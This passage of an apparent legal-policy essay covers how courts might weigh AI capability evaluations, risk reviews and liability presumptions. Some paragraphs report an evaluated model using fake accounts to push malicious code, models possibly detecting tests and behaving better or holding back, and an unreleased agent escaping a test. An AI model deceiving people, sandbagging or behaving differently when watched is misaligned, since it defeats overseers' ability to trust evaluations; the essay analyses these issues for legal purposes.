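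The committee then decided to consult technical experts in October and not to publish the revised draft for comment. It kept a draft, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes a little too far when he writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that the proposal did not survive public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. As of December 2026, federal judges still have only the older rules.

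The latest *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, includes a chapter on AI. Dellefave, a litigator at Holland & Knight, summarises its advice on deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Judges should first ask whether the parties are testing the algorithm, the training data or the system as a whole. They should also ask whether the error rates come from people like those in the case, and whether the system was designed for the purpose at hand. Dellefave adds that credible peer review needs access to the algorithm, its parameters and its training data. That requirement is sensible for a program that identifies suspects, but too strict for someone who only wants to show what a model can do. For example, a chess player can establish that a program beats grandmasters without seeing its parameters.

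The draft Rule 707 would govern evidence that AI produces. A capability evaluation is evidence about an AI system, but it can also be AI-produced, because evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers. If a party offered a table of these grades without calling a witness who could defend them, the opponent could reasonably ask for the draft rule's protections.

### One model, three scores

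*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much an expert's answer depends on the choice of score. The researchers, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 sets of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

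An ordinary score is the share of single answers that are correct. The researchers also calculated the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a group is right (four to each variant), and the chance that all 16 are. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that was right five times out of six has a 5/15, or 33%, chance of passing on that question. For a group of four such questions the chance is (1/3)^4, or about 1%. The same model is certain to get at least one of the 16 right.

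| Model | Single answers correct | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

An expert could truthfully tell a jury that Claude Opus 5.5 can solve 99% of these problems or that it reliably solves 63% of them. The relevant score depends on the legal dispute. Best performance matters more to a claim about dangerous capability, because an intruder who can keep trying needs only one success. If a hospital bought a system to read charts, reliability matters more because the hospital needs it to be right every time.

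An expert also cannot calculate the last column from the first, so someone has to measure consistency directly. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% accuracy would mean that all 16 answers were right in only about 70% of groups. The actual figure was 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

The percentages apply only to this exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one older model had failed it, so the failure rates are higher than on typical easy questions. The human testers, working with pen and paper, also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly.

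### A hacking test under the Daubert factors

In the invented lawsuit described earlier, a state alleges that a developer's model can break into hospital networks without human help. Suppose the state's expert switched off the model's safeguards, gave it hacking tools and had it make ten attempts on each of six practice networks. The model broke in unaided in 12 of the 60 attempts. The developer's expert also had the model make 60 attempts, but with plain instructions and no tools, and all of them failed.

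Another evaluator could repeat either experiment, so both experts formally satisfy the testing factor, but they tested different things. The developer's expert recorded 60 failures with plain instructions. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate with those instructions, but it shows almost nothing about what the model can do with tools. If he wanted to tell the jury that the model cannot break into hospital networks, the judge should exclude that statement and let him describe his results.

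A model may also recognise a test, for example because the practice network has no real patients or is suspiciously easy to enter. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

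An expert who told a court that newer models are safer would have to address the possibility that they only seem safer because they recognize when they are being tested. She could run the same tasks with and without the details that reveal a test. If a model misbehaved in 2% of runs that looked like tests and 9% of runs that looked real, the 2% would be a poor guide to ordinary use. If the rates were equal, she would have some evidence that test awareness did not explain the results, but the model might still be responding to clues she had not noticed and removed.

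Test awareness matters most for propensity. It doesn't undermine the state's evidence of 12 successful break-ins, since a model can't get into a network merely by knowing that the network is a test. But it could undermine the developer's evidence of failed attempts if the model was holding back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that Anthropic's models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

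Models change faster than journals can peer-review and publish studies of them. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they report on came out after that. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions, but by the time they ran the exam it was no longer available and Google was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An expert who didn't notice such a switch would give the court results for the wrong model. That error can matter a lot, since Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of groups and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%.

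Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, because a model that has seen the questions in training may have memorized the answers. This protects the exam but prevents outsiders from checking most of the questions for mistakes. A court could solve this problem for one lawsuit by giving the opposing expert the private questions under a protective order.

Lawyers may confuse the model's error rate with the test's. The test's error rate is how often it marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, not how often Claude Opus 5.5 answers wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. The researchers had another model audit those marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly correct. They did not report a similar audit of answers marked correct, so the rate at which wrong answers passed is less certain. Poor questions are a bigger danger. An earlier check had removed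 115 of 251 question groups for problems such as ambiguous wording, unfaithful variants or an incorrect reference answer. An expert who relies on a benchmark that nobody has checked in this way should expect hard questions about it.

The hacking test is easy to mark because the state's expert can hide a random code on each network and check whether the model returns it. Her estimate of a 20% success rate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32% even if all the attempts are independent. If the 12 successes came from only two of the six networks, it would be more accurate to say that the model can enter some networks and perhaps never enters others.

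The developer might argue that the model had memorised the solution, particularly if the state's expert copied her networks from public hacking exercises. Kelly and colleagues found models giving the textbook answer to a famous riddle after someone had changed a key detail. The expert could check for memorisation in a similar way, by changing the passwords, layout and weaknesses of her networks and repeating the test. If the model then failed, memorisation would be a likely explanation for its earlier successes.

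Error rates need to cover both false positives and missed detections. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, assessed three methods of detecting AI-written text against the five Daubert factors and concluded that none met more than two. These methods look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the AI system leaves in its word choices. One method, KGW, found it in only 9 of 30 watermarked texts, and paraphrasing removed the pattern from all nine.

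That makes a negative result worthless. But KGW did not flag any of 237 human-written texts, which implies a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. On these figures, a positive result is at least about 19 times as likely for a watermarked text as for a human one, so a court might reasonably want to hear about it. The sample was small and the models were modest, but the hacking test also illustrates the general lesson that one result from a method can be good evidence even if the opposite result is almost none.

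No binding standard sets how many attempts evaluators should allow, which tools they should provide or how long they should let a model reason, and these choices can greatly change the result. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of groups with reasoning switched off and in 44.7% at high effort. Low effort lowered GPT-6 Astra's result by only 2.5 percentage points, so a judge can't apply the same correction to every model. As with a demonstration in front of a judge, each expert should settle these choices in advance and report every attempt.

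**General acceptance.** Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all test hacking ability on practice networks, so the state's expert could probably show that her field accepts the technique. It is less clear that the field accepts using those results to predict how a system would perform against a real hospital, which may have staff watching for intruders. In a *Frye* state, much would depend on whether the judge asks about acceptance of the technique or of that prediction.

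A federal judge should probably admit the state's evidence if the expert says that this version of the model broke into practice networks of this kind, with these tools, in about a fifth of attempts. To say that the model can break into hospitals, she also needs evidence that the practice networks resembled hospital networks. Rule 702's fourth requirement calls for this evidence, and capability evaluations are weakest on that requirement.

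### An expert who agrees but is not convinced

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would be a harder case for a judge. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims it had not intended). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

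There is nothing contradictory about this. Suppose that, before reading the report, a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. She also thinks a company's tests would look reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. After reading reassuring results, she should put the chance of low risk at

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

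She agrees with the company, but the tests changed her estimate by only six points. The figures are invented to show how someone can accept a conclusion and still find the evidence for it weak.

If a state sued over these models, it would want the reviewers to criticise the report, while Anthropic would want their best guess. The criticism should be easier to admit as evidence, because the reviewers had read the internal version of the report and could explain, step by step, what would have to be true for its argument to work. A critic also doesn't need to run new tests to show that existing ones leave a possibility open.

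Anthropic would have more trouble getting the best guess admitted. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report, so the state could object that the reviewers lacked sufficient facts to estimate the risk. Experts may rely on other people's data when specialists in their field reasonably would, but these specialists had said this data was inadequate for a confident answer. Anthropic's best reply is that Rule 702 doesn't require confidence, and that evidence about capabilities can support an opinion that those capabilities are limited. A judge might well admit that narrower opinion, but she should be more reluctant to let the jury hear that "METR agrees with Anthropic" without an explanation of how far the agreement goes.

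The jury would probably hear both opinions whichever side called the reviewers, because the other side could use cross-examination to ask about whatever was left out. The testimony would help Anthropic if the state had to prove that the risk was high, since a gap in the evidence for safety is not itself evidence of danger, but it would help the state if Anthropic had to establish safety with confidence.

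METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI doing research and development was very low. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). A lawyer who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of its findings.

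### What judges have done so far

Most rulings on experts and AI concern experts who used a chatbot in their work. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* reports that he couldn't recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources and methods. The judge himself then asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got answers of about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000 on three court computers, and took the variation as a reason to doubt Copilot's reliability.

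The judge's impulse to test the query was sensible, and he did more testing than the expert seems to have documented. But his three answers differ by only about 0.3%, and even three identical answers could all have been wrong. To measure accuracy, he needed the correct figure, which someone could have calculated from the fund's published returns. Because he ran the experiment himself, the parties also had no witness to cross-examine about it. He would have done better to have the expert repeat the query in the courtroom, with both lawyers watching.

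The judge rejected the expert's valuation as speculative in any case, partly because it ignored fees and taxes. He also held that lawyers must disclose an expert's use of AI, and that he would require a *Frye* hearing before admitting such evidence. The ruling is trial-level, so it doesn't bind other courts.

Federal judges have mostly looked at whether the expert could support the work without the AI. In *In re Celsius Network* (2023), the judge excluded a valuation report that an AI had written in 72 hours, because it did not cite the underlying data and the expert had not reviewed the source material. The expert could still testify from his own knowledge. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), the judge admitted an expert who had used ChatGPT only to check conclusions he had already reached. In a copyright case against Anthropic, opposing experts disagreed about how many of Claude's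 prompts and outputs a fair sample should contain. At the hearing, however, the two sides argued about a nonexistent article cited in the declaration of one of Anthropic's experts. Anthropic's side admitted using AI to format the citations, and it had missed the error when checking them. The judge struck the paragraph citing the article and considered the mistake when weighing the rest of the declaration.

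*Musk v. OpenAI* required a judge to screen expert opinion about AI risk. Elon Musk alleged that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments to him by pursuing profit, and offered Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it presents substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks. She excluded the fourth, that these risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately.

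OpenAI objected that the third opinion was little more than Russell's "say-so". The judge answered that Russell's long experience was a sufficient basis for it, and that he had also cited the huge private investments in AI. In the fourth opinion, Russell cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt these estimates as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. The judge also thought that such unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

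The judge objected to Russell's use of other people's numbers, but she did not find that an AI catastrophe was unlikely. In the same order she found that a damages expert had adequately explained his estimate that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value, and she said that whether she agreed with it was not the issue. An expert on AI risk who had built an estimate from test results, and could defend each step, would have a better chance than Russell did of getting a number before a jury. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess has one advantage over Russell's numbers, which is that they produced it themselves.

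The opinions the judge admitted were also those that least required testing by an expert. Russell did not assess OpenAI's own safety practices, and the judge held that he didn't have to, since general evidence about risk was relevant to Musk's theory. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, Russell was Musk's only expert witness on the technology, and his testimony did not show that OpenAI had breached any specific commitment. Nor could a jury have learned from it what OpenAI's systems could do.

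### Developers' experts and independent ones

The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer. They have the original weights, versions without safeguards, and months of practice at getting good performance from it. They also have salaries and often shares that depend on the company, and they can decide which tests to run. Rule 702 doesn't exclude experts for being employees, and excluding them would be a mistake because the court might lose the only person who has tested the relevant version.

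Kelly and colleagues' exam shows how an employer's interest might affect an evaluation and how to check for it. The researchers work for Google and counted refusals as wrong answers, and only Anthropic's models refused. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for consistent performance from 67.4% to 63.0%. But they published both figures, so a reader who disagrees with the choice can use the higher one. Counting all refusals and technical failures as correct would have swapped only three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

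The way the researchers selected questions may have put Google's own models at a disadvantage. They used a panel of older models that included three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of older models from the same company, the exam would contain more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to get wrong. OpenAI's models did take the top two places. The panel's makeup may not be the reason, but an opposing expert should ask about it. Cross-examining a researcher about her salary won't reveal sources of bias other than her employment.

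Independent experts depend on developers too. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their October review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since begun giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

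A published review can work under those terms, since readers can decide how far to trust METR, but an expert witness must disclose the facts and data she considered. If METR's staff testified for Anthropic about the redacted evidence, the state would be entitled to see it, probably under a protective order. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a strong reason to let another expert examine it.

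The state might struggle to find another expert. Few people outside the large developers have run serious tests of dangerous capabilities, and some have signed confidentiality agreements with the company the state wants to sue. Others may hesitate to testify against a developer whose cooperation they need for their next project. A court that appointed its own expert would choose from the same small group.

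If only one side can find a well-qualified expert, the judge should be wary of treating the lack of a rival opinion as agreement. She could at least require the developer's expert to run tests the state proposes and report all the results. Even an academic who has never broken into a network could propose 60 more attempts with better tools.

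## Who bears the burden of proof

If a court is still undecided about what an AI system did after hearing the experts, the party with the burden of proof loses. That is normally the claimant, who often has the fewest records. Some rules shift the burden or require the court to presume a fact, and four of them could matter in disputes about AI.

An invented accident shows how these rules differ. Clara uses an AI agent to run the appliances in the home she shares with her elderly father. One morning the water heater reaches 70°C instead of its usual 50°C, and her father is badly scalded in the shower. He thinks the agent changed the setting. The developer, which keeps the agent's logs on its own servers, suggests that Clara changed it or that the heater was faulty. Under the default rule, the father must prove what happened and why the developer is legally responsible.

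### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, the father could rely on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if they took every care. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. The manufacturer in the network case therefore couldn't use it, and neither could someone whose shopping agent had only lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

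The father must still prove a defect, his injury and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One wrong command isn't enough to prove that an agent is defective, because people may not be entitled to expect one that never errs, but a known error rate might be enough. In a 2015 case about pacemakers under the old directive, the EU Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a batch with an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that the device itself was faulty.

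Under Article 9, once the father has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A photograph of the heater's display, a medical report and proof that the agent could control the heater might be enough. This would largely free him from the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which would matter if the log ran to millions of lines.

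Article 10 then lists the situations in which the court presumes part of the claim. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive doesn't specify how, so the last column gives the most likely rebuttals.

| What has happened or what the father shows | What the court presumes | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Other evidence that the agent was safe enough |
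| The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The breach did not make the agent less safe |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | The agent was correctly following an instruction |
| The agent is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | The heater's thermostat had failed |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both | The proof was not that difficult, or another explanation is more likely |

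The penalty for failing to disclose may not apply if the developer has already deleted the evidence. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the father has three years to sue from when he knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. If the developer routinely deletes logs after six months and he sues after two years, it can arguably comply by disclosing whatever it still has. He would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

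That presumption has limits. A model with a trillion parameters is very hard to explain, but it may be easy to prove that it sent the heater a command. If the log contains the line "set temperature to 70", the father has no great difficulty proving causation, though he may have great difficulty showing what was wrong with the agent. He must also show that the defect or the causal link is "likely", which the Directive doesn't define. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where that is already the ordinary civil standard. It would help much more in Germany, where civil judges must normally be firmly convinced that a fact is true. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

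The developer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. For an AI agent, the parties could dispute whether anyone could have elicited the faulty behaviour at the time. If an outside researcher had already published a prompt that made similar agents ignore temperature limits, the developer would struggle to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Member states may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

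Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and several will probably be late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, by Reed Smith's count. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December. If Clara's father lived in a state that missed the deadline, he couldn't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could. Even in Germany, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects it to remain unclear when a software error justifies compensation until the first rulings.

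The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, covering fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough.

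One gap concerns AI systems that cause harm before release, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists among the issues in the debate. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer whose unreleased agent escaped from a test could use that defence. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Under such a law, someone would have to establish that a model had this capability before its company could be liable, and lawmakers might be tempted to presume it from something easier to measure.

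### A capability presumed from computing power

The EU's AI Act already uses a presumption of capability for regulatory purposes. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

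This number is fairly easy to check. For a standard language model, the operations needed for the main stage of training are roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data),

where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 and is over the line. A regulator can estimate this without testing the model, and nobody has to argue about prompts.

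But computing power is only a proxy for capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. That is well under the threshold, yet the model rivalled leading models of the time on many tests. The Commission can designate such a model as equivalent in capability or impact, but then it has to make the case itself. The threshold also stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while the best models keep improving, so each year more models cross it without being anywhere near the most advanced.

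Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from high-impact capabilities). If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

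A provider could support its argument by showing that its model scores far below the leading models on a wide range of tests. This is much easier than proving that a model can't do something at all, because the provider is comparing its model with what other models have been observed to do. But a provider that wants a low score has no reason to draw out its model's best performance. The Commission would therefore need to know how hard the testers tried, and ideally would have its own testers try too.

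The presumption barely helps Clara's father. Even if the agent's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that is not evidence about his heater. He might argue that the provider neglected the extra duties and so broke a mandatory safety rule, which would trigger the presumption of defect in Article 10. But the broken rule must be meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered, and the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are meant to prevent disasters on a much larger scale.

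### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In English criminal cases, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours whoever relies on the computer. The Post Office scandal showed the consequences. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran local branches. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures.

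The older law put the burden on the prosecution. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that under section 69 of a 1984 act, a party relying on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and the presumption replaced it. If the defendant shows that the software *may* have been malfunctioning, the burden moves back to the party relying on the computer evidence.

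This standard is low on paper, but a subpostmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall had little chance of meeting it, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra's expert received less data than he had asked for, and a jury convicted her in 2010. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect tried to make defendants prove that no money was missing.

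The most thorough findings about the software came from a civil case, *Bates v Post Office* (2019), brought by about 550 claimants. Both sides called computer experts, and lawyers cross-examined Fujitsu's staff. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was nowhere near robust, that its 2010 replacement still had many bugs, and that bugs could and did create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu's own log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, was among the most useful evidence. These findings concern the system in general, and the parties settled before the judge could decide which claimants' shortfalls were false.

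Even a very accurate system can produce accusations that are often false. Suppose 10,000 branches submit monthly accounts and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. The system is 99.99% accurate, but it produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by subpostmasters cause another 12, half of all shortfalls are false, and a shortfall alone is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. A presumption that the computer usually works doesn't establish how likely a particular shortfall is to be genuine, which is what the court needed to know.

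Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the problem to the Law Commission's reasoning, which he says was based on breath-testing devices. A breath tester takes one kind of measurement, and a technician can check it with a sample of known strength. Nobody could check Horizon's accounts that easily. Restoring section 69 might not have helped much. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills, and the Post Office would have had no trouble finding an employee to vouch for Horizon.

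In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill. *Victims and Courts Bill*, a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, says the amendment would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a government minister said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion". The sponsors returned with a redrafted version in March, when the Conservative peer Lord Keen said the need to remove the legal presumption on computer evidence was "now clear", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The presumption was still in force then.

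According to Mayer Brown, the presumption was never introduced in civil cases, so it wouldn't affect Clara's father if he sued in England. But if prosecutors charged Clara with causing the injury and relied on the agent's log, which records "user requested 70°C", the court would presume the log was right until she produced some evidence that it might be wrong. The developer would hold most of that evidence.

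An AI agent also makes it harder to define "working correctly". Clara may have told it to make the water hotter, and the agent may have interpreted this as 70°C and logged its interpretation as her request. No component would have failed, and a technician who inspected the software might truthfully report that it was operating normally. The government proposes to limit reform to evidence that software generates, excluding messages it merely records. The reform would cover the agent's summary of her request but not Clara's own words, so a court would need both.

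### Accidents that speak for themselves

In the United States, the father could sue for negligence and ask the jury to infer it from the accident itself. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The classic case is the 1863 English decision *Byrne v. Boadle*, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong, but barrels seldom fall from windows unless someone has been careless.

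American courts generally require an accident of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, and evidence that sufficiently rules out other causes, including the claimant's own conduct. Many also ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. In most states the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to, and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. A few states presume negligence instead.

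The father would first have to show who controlled the temperature, which is difficult because Clara, the heater's manufacturer and the agent's developer could all have affected it. Inspecting the heater and getting a copy of the log might rule out two of the three. He would then have to persuade the court that a carefully built agent ordinarily doesn't scald people, and that claim is doubtful if even the best agents err at a known rate.

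Suppose careful developers' agents scald one household in 100,000 a year and careless developers' agents scald ten. If 5% of households have a careless developer's agent, the share of scaldings that involve carelessness is

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%.

Even if carelessness makes an accident ten times as likely, most accidents happen to customers of careful developers when few households have a careless developer's agent. If 20% of households had one, about 71% of accidents would involve a careless developer, and it would be reasonable to infer carelessness from an accident. The inference is easy when a barrel falls from a warehouse because careful warehouse operators almost never drop one. For an AI system, the inference is reasonable only when careful developers have nearly eliminated the error or when carelessness is common.

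When the error rate is known, the father may have a better argument that doesn't need the inference. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. At one scalding per 100,000 households a year and $200,000 per injury, the expected harm is $2 per household a year. If having the agent ask for confirmation before heating water above 60°C would cost each household less than that in money and inconvenience, leaving it out would be negligent by Hand's test, and the developer's own error statistics would be the father's best evidence.

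### Should the developer have to prove its case?

The main argument for shifting the burden is that the developer has the evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by design* observes that manufacturers typically know far more about how their products work than the people the products injure. The developer can find out in a few minutes what its agent did, whereas an injured person may need a lawsuit. If the developer loses when the evidence is missing, it also has a reason to keep good logs. For similar reasons, advertising law requires sellers to have evidence before they make a claim.

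According to an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI believes the Directive's changes upset a balanced system, increase legal uncertainty and risk abusive lawsuits. The federation wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better.

Whether shifting the burden of proof invites abusive lawsuits depends on how much a claimant must show first. Suppose a million households use the agent, and each year it scalds 5 people while 200 others in those households are scalded for unrelated reasons. If owning the agent and having a burn were enough to shift the burden, the developer could face 205 claims and might lose many that had nothing to do with its product. But only about 2% of the scaldings involve an error by the agent, so a claimant with no other evidence hasn't shown that a causal link is "likely" under Article 10.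 Evidence that the water temperature suddenly jumped from 50°C to 70°C would make the claim much stronger, though the developer could still defeat it with a reliable log.

Developers also object that they would have to prove a negative. This objection is strong if the dispute is over whether the system can ever do something, as in the Dutch case about Grok. It is much weaker if the dispute is over whether the agent changed one heater's temperature on one morning, because a complete log could prove that it didn't.

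Liability could also deter useful systems. Clara's agent might prevent 50 scaldings a year by spotting faulty heaters and cause 5, and a developer that pays for the 5 gets no credit in court for preventing the 50. This is mainly an objection to making careful developers pay at all. Moving the burden of proof to developers adds to the problem only when they lose cases in which their systems did nothing wrong, and a developer with good logs should seldom lose such a case. A small company that can't afford to keep good logs, or to hire an expert to explain them, has more reason to worry.

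## Anthropic v. Department of War and the review of a government's risk finding

When a government department decides that an AI system is a security risk, the developer can sue, but the court mostly asks whether the department documented adequate reasons. Two federal courts conducted this kind of review in 2026, in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In August, a judge in California rejected the Department's finding. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a very similar finding under a different statute.

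American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label lets the Department exclude suppliers who might sabotage its computer systems.

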